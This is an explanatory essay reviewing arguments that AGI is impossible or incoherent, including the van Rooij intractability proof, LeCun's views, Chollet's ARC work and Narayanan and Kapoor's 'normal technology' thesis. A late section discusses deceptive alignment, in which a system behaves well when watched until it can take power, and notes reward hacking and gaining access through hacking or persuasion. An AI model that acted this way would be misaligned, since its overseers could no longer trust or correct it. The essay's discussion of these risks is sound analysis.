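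Her data also contain no errors, she knows that a suitable program exists, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

### The proof

The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem known to be hard, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size is right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−a)), where a is a constant between 0 and 1. If a is ½, the margin over a coin toss is about 0.1% when n is 100 and less than 10⁻³⁰ when n is 10,000. The task is to determine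 which case holds. This is intractable, which follows from a result that Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

Now suppose that Ingenia has a polynomial-time learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat the strings x as situations and the bits y as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method on the examples to get a program.
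3. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program. If the method succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1%.
5. If the best program is noticeably better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

The answer will almost always be right. When a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method must sometimes find one that clearly beats chance, and when none exists, no program within the size limit can clearly beat chance. The procedure takes polynomial time, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. Since it isn't, Ingenia's method cannot exist. The argument assumes a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP, which also rules out fast methods that use random numbers.

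Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades will differ greatly from people and will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They call such systems "decoys" because they seem human until somebody tests them rigorously. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because these also have to work in an unlimited range of situations. They also don't think engineers could build a mind one ability at a time, since a tractable way to make and join the parts would be a tractable way to make the whole.

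### Why a learner needs assumptions

Learning from examples can fail when the examples fit more than one pattern of behaviour. If two yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are four possible situations. A pattern of behaviour gives a yes or a no in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns. A learner that has seen the right answer in three situations can rule out all but two patterns. Those two give different answers in the fourth situation, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

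With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations and 2^(2¹⁰⁰) patterns that assign a yes or no to each situation, a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. A trillion examples would cover fewer than one situation in a billion billion. For any situation not among the examples, exactly half of the patterns that fit the examples give a yes and half give a no. A learner that treats all patterns as equally likely can therefore do no better than guess in a new situation, however many examples it has seen.

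The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. Averaged over all possible patterns, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, so a method that predicts the opposite of whatever happened before does as well as one that predicts more of the same. But almost all of these patterns are indistinguishable from random noise, and people couldn't learn them either. The theorems leave open whether a method can do well on the patterns that actually occur.

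Suppose the learner knows that the right answer depends on only one of the 100 bits. Then there are only 200 candidate rules, because the answer either matches one of the bits or is its opposite. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, so twenty examples will almost always leave only the right one. The learner can then answer correctly in all 2¹⁰⁰ situations.

Ingenia's size limit also gives her some structure to work with, because it excludes nearly all patterns. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits. With about 70,000 random examples, she could be 99% certain that any of these programs that fitted them all would be right at least 99% of the time. So she wouldn't need an astronomical amount of data, but she would have trouble finding a program that fits. She couldn't try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, and for some patterns there seems to be no faster method.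 A good cipher, for example, is a short program, but its output looks random to anyone without the key.

The proof shows that some patterns are as hard to learn as a cipher. It would count against AGI only if human behaviour were one of those patterns.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The procedure for solving Perfect-vs-Chance therefore gives Ingenia's method examples that may look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour well could fail on those examples, and then the procedure would not work.

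The proof does hold if Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But then the theorem shows only that no tractable method can learn everything that a short, efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy says computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "labelling ImageNet photographs" and leave every step unchanged. The conclusion would then be that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would lead to the false conclusion that no machine could feasibly learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

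Van Rooij and colleagues set Ingenia the low bar of beating chance, which makes the mismatch worse. Suppose her task is to continue English sentences, and that at any point 100 out of 50,000 words would sound natural. Random guessing then succeeds 0.2% of the time. A program that always answers "the" succeeds at least about 5% of the time, because roughly one in twenty words in English text is "the". This program is useless, but its wide margin over chance doesn't shrink as the sentences get longer. For this piece of human behaviour, one line of code is enough to do the task that van Rooij and colleagues call intractable in their theorem. Beating chance is hard only for distributions without such obvious regularities.

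Learning theorists often require a learner to succeed even in the worst case. In *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima describe a standard model in which a learner must learn every function in a class from every distribution of examples. A learner that fails this test may still learn most things of interest. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, makes the same point about NP-hard problems, arguing that someone may solve a particular case by exploiting a regularity in it, or may not need to solve it at all. In later work, Hirahara and Nanashima used a form of compression to characterise the sequences that an efficient method can learn to predict. Human behaviour has many regularities that make compression possible. For example, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences and play legal chess moves.

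These regularities don't prove that the rest of human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy says he has not shown this, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a tractable method that provably finds it. That is a fair demand of someone who claims mathematical certainty, but most forecasters claim less. They can be confident without a proof, as an engineer can be confident that batteries will improve.

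### Evolution and children

Human minds exist, so some natural process was able to produce them. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) reasons that if producing creatures capable of human language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, without which people would not be here to notice. He would rather doubt P ≠ NP than believe in such luck. A less drastic option is that the particular problem evolution solved was never intractable.

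The body of the 2024 paper does not discuss evolution as a counterexample. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that natural selection did not perform Ingenia's task, because it had no examples of human behaviour to imitate and no target to match. They could add that it had billions of years, whereas their forecast covers only a few decades.

This answer is correct but incomplete, because time alone can't explain evolution's success. Suppose that 10⁴⁰ organisms have ever lived. If each had been a random trial, those trials could have covered every setting of only about 133 bits, while the human genome has billions. Evolution must have built on partial successes, which is possible only if small changes are often small improvements. So the route to human intelligence had some structure that a search could exploit. This doesn't show whether engineers can exploit similar structure in a reasonable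 time.

Children are a closer match to Ingenia, because they learn to talk from examples of human behaviour within a few years. The theorem covers any learning method, so it applies to a child's brain as much as to a computer. If human language were among the patterns that no tractable method can learn, children could not learn it.

A defender of the theorem might say that children have a head start, because evolution gave them brains suited to human language and social life. Learning theorists call a built-in preference for some patterns over others an inductive bias, and engineers would have to find a good one. They have done so for images. A convolutional neural network applies the same small detector to every part of an image, so what it learns about edges in one corner carries over to the rest. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody knows of a bias that would lead to AGI and that perhaps nobody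 ever will, but he knows of no proof that engineers can't find one. The theorem doesn't support the claim that the right bias is too hard to find, which is a conjecture about engineering.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and linguistics, reported on a talk by van Rooij. The report describes learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The paper's abstract does not include this qualification. Successful machine learning depends on assumptions of this kind.

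### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy replied to the proof by van Rooij and her colleagues in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published it. He says they treat it as significant that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. He argues that this condition excludes very little, since a computer can efficiently produce endless strings that no person would ever say. In a later article, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale, and the main text does not address his objection. No repaired version of the proof seems to have been published.

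One possible repair is to argue that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour might include patterns as hard to learn as any cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. If the examples include the person's written steps, learning may become much easier. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could predict the result, but that isn't an interesting limit on intelligence. People also mostly follow algorithms that somebody has already written down, such as a cipher they are given along with its key, and a machine could learn those from the description instead of having to discover them from examples.

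Any repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Even with one, the proof might not rule out AGI. For example, a Go program that learns to win with moves no human would consider gets better at Go while becoming less human-like. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and such systems would often have to do things that people would not. Developers can also train a system by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, such as a program that runs correctly. Ingenia has only examples of what people do, so a proof that she must fail would not show that developers who train systems on results must fail.

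## The view that "general intelligence" is not a coherent target

Some critics think the question of whether AGI is possible has no answer because the term is too confused. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard "AGI" as a sales term. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think building something called AGI would have no sudden consequences.

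The term is vague, but vague terms can have clear cases. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. The blogger Scott Alexander argues similarly in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which answers the psychologist's complaint that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity. Alexander says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects later models to be more intelligent still and eventually to surpass people.

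Alexander's reply shows that superhuman intelligence is a meaningful idea, because a machine that beat everyone at every task would be more intelligent than people by any sensible standard. But a machine that beat them at half of all tasks would have no clear rank, and the reply doesn't settle such cases. GPT-6 is easy to compare with GPT-3 because it is better at almost everything, while a person and a pocket calculator are each better at something, which makes them hard to compare.

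The argument about catastrophe also doesn't need the term, since Carlsmith's version relies on particular abilities such as hacking and persuasion. Many public warnings mix precise and vague claims. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans. That phrase has no definite meaning, but he also warned that coming models could automate AI research and speed up weapons research, and people can test for those abilities. An objection to the word "AGI" weakens the argument about catastrophe only if it also applies to particular abilities like these.

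### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long disliked the term "AGI". In a talk in Paris in February 2025, he called it "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialised (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). That December, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

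LeCun and three co-authors then set out the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about, seeing and planning, and that people are bad at most other things but don't notice because they judge themselves by human standards. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Bats find their way by echoes far better than people could.

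They add that people can represent only an infinitesimal share of all possible functions, which are rules that assign an output to every input. As a rough illustration, there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) functions that give a yes-or-no answer for every string of 100 bits. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it has 2^(10¹⁵) possible states and can represent at most that many of these functions. To be able to represent all of them, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ bits of storage, more than a million billion times as much.

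Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis agreed that no finite system can do this, and that any real system must specialise to some degree. He used "general intelligence" to mean a design that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm. He thought it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

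Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain resembles a Turing machine in theory, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The calculation is correct, but it has little to do with what people usually mean by general intelligence. No computer that anyone could build would pass the test either, and nearly all the functions that people can't represent are noise. Similarly, someone who can read every English book can read almost none of the possible strings of letters, because most of them are gibberish, but it would be odd to conclude that she reads only a narrow range of books.

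Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine is not much better. A home computer from the 1980s can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Carrying out a procedure is much easier than finding the right one. His examples of human inventions are more persuasive, because evolution can't have selected people for their ability to design airliners. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are not very good at chess compared with computers, but they don't show that people can do only a few things. Some blind people have even learned to find their way by echolocation, clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes.

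The two men disagreed much more about the concept than about existing machines. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, and that both men said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun also wants researchers to build something that most people would call AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything they do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This goal is more demanding than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers only paid work, and not all of it. It is also somewhat vague, because they don't say which tasks count as useful. A system that met this goal could learn to outperform people at strategy, hacking and persuasion, so LeCun's objection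 to the word "general" is no reason to think the system would be safe.

Their prediction that specialised systems will outperform general ones is relevant to particular abilities. They argue that a system with limited resources will predict the shapes of proteins better if it doesn't also have to fold laundry, and that training on one task can make a system worse at another. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. If they are right, dangerous skills may appear in separate systems instead of in one. But they also expect engineers to combine specialised systems into larger ones, and Carlsmith's argument allows for a group of systems that are dangerous only together.

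### Whether cognitive skill can be separated from the rest

Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that humans can. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that cognitive skill can be separated from physical and social skill in this way. She discussed the problem in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Science*.

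A nurse judging whether an elderly patient is well enough to go home watches how he gets out of a chair, and she suspects from his manner that he is too proud to mention a fall. It is hard to say which part of her judgement is cognitive. If no part is distinctly cognitive, a machine could do well on a written nursing exam and still lack the judgement the exam is supposed to measure.

How much this matters depends on the task. Experience of bodies and of other people is probably essential for nursing and for leading a rebellion. It matters much less for finding a security flaw in a program, because everything relevant is in the code. Persuasion is somewhere in between, since it can happen entirely in writing but depends on understanding the reader. Mitchell's doubt is therefore a reason to expect machines to be weaker at some of the abilities that could bring power, but not a reason to expect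 weakness in every one.

### Bender and Hanna on the uses of the term

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who claim to be building it. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no short definition. Under a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a system would count as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit.

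The profit test is a poor definition. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and a generally intelligent machine given away for free would earn nothing. But other definitions may still be good, and a term can be meaningful even if companies have an interest in it. Food companies profit from the word "organic", for example, but people can still check whether a farmer used synthetic pesticides.

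Hanna and Bender's more important complaint is that belief in AGI lets politicians and executives put off social problems by promising that a machine will solve them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that people needn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also blame promises of AGI for helping to motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. This complaint doesn't depend on the term being vague, since the hope of building even a perfectly defined AGI would be a bad reason to neglect emissions now. It also includes no estimate of how dangerous a capable machine would be.

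Bender also argued, in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning the words themselves, cannot learn what those words mean. They imagined a clever octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and begins to impersonate one of the people. This works for small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

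Unlike Searle's Chinese room, which behaves perfectly without understanding, Bender's octopus reveals its lack of understanding when it fails. Her argument therefore predicts that machines trained on text will fail at particular tasks, such as giving practical advice about unfamiliar situations. Researchers can test this prediction without agreeing on what "general intelligence" or "understanding" means.

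### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing but deny that effects on the world will follow quickly. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he still expected AI to transform the world over decades.

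Their reason is that a new method has no economic effect until somebody turns it into a product and people change how they work. Electric generators were common for almost forty years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Safety concerns cause further delay. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

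*AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) argues that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, would leave room for doubt about whether it had been achieved and would not have immediate effects. Kapoor and Narayanan say the definition in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world as well as a machine. For example, whether an AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could settle it. The list of economically valuable tasks also keeps changing, because automation makes tasks cheaper and people then move to other work.

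*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself foresees systems that chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to. Such systems would be AGI or close to it. The objection to the word "normal" is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it, because their claim is about how quickly such systems would change the world.

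Slow adoption gives some protection against sudden mass unemployment, but less against a dangerous system, which might need access to only a few important computers. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research long before hospitals or law firms adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI systems might one day improve themselves without limit, and that this could have sudden effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a lecture, Narayanan says that their framework holds "unless and until" that happens. They point out that a system could count as AGI without being able to improve itself like this, or the reverse. So they reject AGI as a milestone but accept that a more specific ability might be one.

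They also distinguish capability, which is how well a system does the tasks people set it, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A highly capable system without access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons has little power. People decide what access it gets, and they can also monitor its actions and design machinery that shuts down when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly adopt such controls because uncontrolled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they want regulators to add pressure where needed. They exclude military AI from the analysis, although armies may have unusually strong reasons to hand decisions to machines.

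This distinction applies to every particular ability, whatever the system that has it is called. But a few abilities are themselves ways of getting power. A system good enough at hacking could gain access that nobody gave it, and a persuasive system could talk someone into granting it access. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI to find and fix security flaws first. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes their view that people can control advanced AI without first making sure that it has the right aims.

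### Machines that take orders too literally

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against a well-known story in which somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the order literally, realises that power would help, and seizes the world's resources, including those that people need to survive.

They reply that a system without common sense would fail long before it could do much harm, because organisations try out new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

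Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that some training methods encourage this kind of mistake. Developers once used reinforcement learning to train a program to race a boat in a video game, and it learned to keep circling and hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that agents built to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

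This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will misunderstand its orders, but not to Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, in which a machine can understand what people want and still have a different goal. Such a machine would have a reason to get the paperclips without stealing them, because theft would get it shut down. The early tests would remove clumsy machines and leave the ones that behave well when watched. Tests before adoption also come too late if a system does harm while its developers are still training it.

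Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this problem as deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to act on its own. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and safeguards elsewhere can limit the damage if they miss something. These reasons for optimism about detecting deception are much weaker than the argument about the robot, which gives itself away by stealing the paperclips.

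## The view that present methods will not lead to general intelligence

Yann LeCun expects machines to outperform people one day, but he doesn't think that scaling up LLMs, by training larger models on more data with more computing power, will achieve this. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that people had put hundreds of billions of dollars into an industry that was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and that LLMs would not reach it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

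The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher François Chollet have similar doubts. In a March 2025 survey of AI experts quoted in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet disagree with the AI companies about which method will work and how long it will take, but their arguments give no reason to think AGI is impossible.

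### How much data a child sees

LeCun often compares an LLM's training data with what a small child sees. A large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 3 bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes (TB). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her optic nerves carry 2 megabytes (MB) a second, her brain has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB,

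or nearly twice as much. LeCun was still using the comparison in July 2026, when he argued at a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier version, which Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*, the child took in 50 times as much data as the language model, mainly because LeCun assumed that each nerve fibre carried ten times as much data as in the newer version. The newer rate is more realistic, since the neuroscientist Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or about 2.5 MB a second for two eyes.

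Measured in words instead of bytes, the LLM receives far more data than a child. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a university web page, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four. The LLM's 20 trillion training tokens are roughly 15 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. The page presents this as evidence that LLMs learn much less efficiently than children do.

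So critics use one count to argue that LLMs have had too little data and the other to argue that they need too much. LeCun can reconcile the two arguments by saying that a child needs few words because she has already learned from watching what most of them refer to. That is a plausible theory of how children learn language, but neither count is evidence for it.

A byte count also doesn't measure how much there is to learn. An hour of raw video of a blank wall takes up more storage than the text of an encyclopaedia. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, because these systems learn by predicting one part of their data from another, which would be impossible if the parts were unrelated. But children born blind receive almost none of the 115 TB, and they still develop general intelligence by learning about the world through touch, movement and hearing. Their case fits LeCun's view that experience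 of the world matters, but it counts against measuring that experience in bytes.

The comparison shows that text is a small part of the data available. Developers already train models on images, sound and video too, so a shortage of text would be a reason to change the data and not necessarily the method.

### Whether errors accumulate

In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument that LLMs could not produce long, correct answers. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that at every step there is a probability e of an error that ruins the answer, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model can't undo them. The probability that an answer of n steps is correct is then

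P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 1%, the model succeeds about 37% of the time over 100 steps and less than 1% of the time over 500. Reducing e to 0.1% only delays this decline, as the success rate falls to the same level after about ten times as many steps.

The arithmetic is right, but errors in real answers are not independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten and errs at 10% of the steps on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it solves 90% of problems that take 100 steps, because all its errors fall in the other 10%.

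Models can also correct themselves. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of its errors, only 0.05% of steps are left with an error, and it succeeds about 78% of the time over 500 steps. In a passage quoted in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet explains that OpenAI's o3, a model from December 2024, tries an enormous number of chains of reasoning and backtracks when one fails. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say the defining theme of 2025 was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a particular task.

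A model can correct only the errors it can detect. Automatic tests show programmers whether their code works. According to Summify's machine-made summary of a March 2026 interview, Chollet attributes the success of AI coding agents partly to such checks. Nobody has a similar test for a business plan whose results will take five years to appear. LeCun's formula may therefore be roughly right for long tasks without feedback, although people are also bad at those tasks.

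### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet's objection is that scaling produces skill, which he distinguishes from intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and includes weights for how valuable each one is. For a single task, it comes to roughly

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

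Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is how much it has practised. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what it practised. If two people reach the same standard at bridge, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A machine that passes an exam by memorising the answers shows no intelligence, because the generalisation difficulty is zero.

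The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, a report on a 2025 talk, describes how he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new roads to places nobody has reached. In his view, a company with enough training data can build a machine that has many skills but cannot handle tasks the data doesn't cover. His evidence was that models grew enormously for years but barely improved on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

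Chollet has partly changed his mind since then. In June 2024, when he argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs would not lead to AGI, no model had come close to solving the puzzles. That December, a specialised version of o3 matched human performance on the original set. In January 2025, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence.

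He credited the improvement to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its approach while working on a problem, rather than to larger training runs. He still maintains that scaling up the initial training is not enough. The abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* says that large-scale training "has plateaued on true generalization". His position is now compatible with rapid progress by systems built around an LLM, provided that something other than the LLM does the adapting.

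Even if Chollet is right about what intelligence is, a machine that learns inefficiently can still be very capable. A machine that became an excellent hacker only after the equivalent of a thousand years' practice would score badly on his measure despite its skill. A company could pay for that training once and then run a million copies of the result.

Practice is less useful when the situation keeps changing. Scientific research consists largely of problems nobody has solved, and a machine that tried to take power would face people who changed their defences in response. If machines adapt badly to novelty, they will be weaker in some of the abilities on Carlsmith's list.

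### Symbols, memory and world models

The critics also argue that LLMs lack parts that a mind needs. Marcus has argued since the 1990s that one of these is a way to handle symbols, as algebra and computer programs do. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a simple neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it learns to copy other even numbers too. But if it is given 1111, it answers 1110, because every answer in its training ended in 0. A person would infer the rule "output = input", which applies to any number.

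Marcus therefore favours hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and a symbolic component applies explicit rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), for example, a language model suggests points and lines to add to a geometry problem, and a separate program deduces what follows from them. The program avoids the logical mistakes a language model can make, but it relies on the model to suggest useful additions.

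Chollet's new laboratory, Ndea, is working on a related plan for a system that would solve each new problem by writing a short program for it. There are too many possible programs to try them all. If a program has 20 steps and there are 100 options for each, there are 10⁴⁰ programs. If a neural network can narrow each choice to the three most promising options, about 3.5 billion remain, which a computer can search. The system would store useful pieces of its programs in a library and reuse them. According to Summify, Chollet thinks that the code of a true AGI might be under 10,000 lines long and would work on a separate store of knowledge.

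Marcus has not changed his mind. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared a year before GPT-4, and neural networks improved greatly afterwards. In July 2025 he argued that this progress had vindicated him, because models such as o3 did better when they could write and run code, which made them hybrids. He has a point, but it makes his view a much weaker reason to doubt AGI, because if connecting an LLM to an ordinary programming language supplies the missing part, AI companies have already found it.

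It is also unclear whether engineers have to build the symbolic part separately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar computer games without instructions. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This supports Marcus's belief that symbols are useful for reasoning, but suggests that a trained model can come to use them by itself. However, the games have exact rules, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that ARC Prize does not regard success at them as proof of AGI.

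Another missing part is continual learning, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. An LLM's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed once its developers release it. Updating the weights after every conversation is risky because new learning can erase old learning. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

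Developers work around the problem by letting models keep notes and search through them, which can help a great deal. Astra did much better at ARC Prize's games when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. But written notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning. A violinist can't pass on her skill to someone who has never held a violin by leaving instructions, however detailed. Nobody knows how many jobs depend on this kind of learning, so it is hard to say how much the gap matters.

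LeCun's list of missing parts, in the talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, starts with world models and also includes memory and the ability to plan. In the lecture at Brown, he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions.

That is hard to reconcile with Astra's play, which relied on modelling how each game would respond. LeCun's claim is easier to defend if limited to the physical world. IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, reports that he told an audience in Seoul that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. He said most information about the real world is much harder to predict, and gave robots and self-driving cars as evidence.

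### What AMI Labs is building

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to build world models. The company raised $1.03 billion within three months, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

LeCun thinks a network will not learn a world model by predicting the next frame of a video, as an LLM predicts the next token, because most of the detail is unpredictable. When a plate falls on a stone floor, anyone can predict that it will break, but not where each piece will land. A network penalized for every wrong pixel will waste capacity on the pieces or produce a blur that averages all the places where they might land.

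LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which doesn't try to predict the pixels. An encoder, E, turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor, P, takes the embedding of the present observation and a proposed action, and predicts the embedding of the next observation. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Slightly simplified, it is the average of

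‖P(E(oₖ), aₖ) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E),

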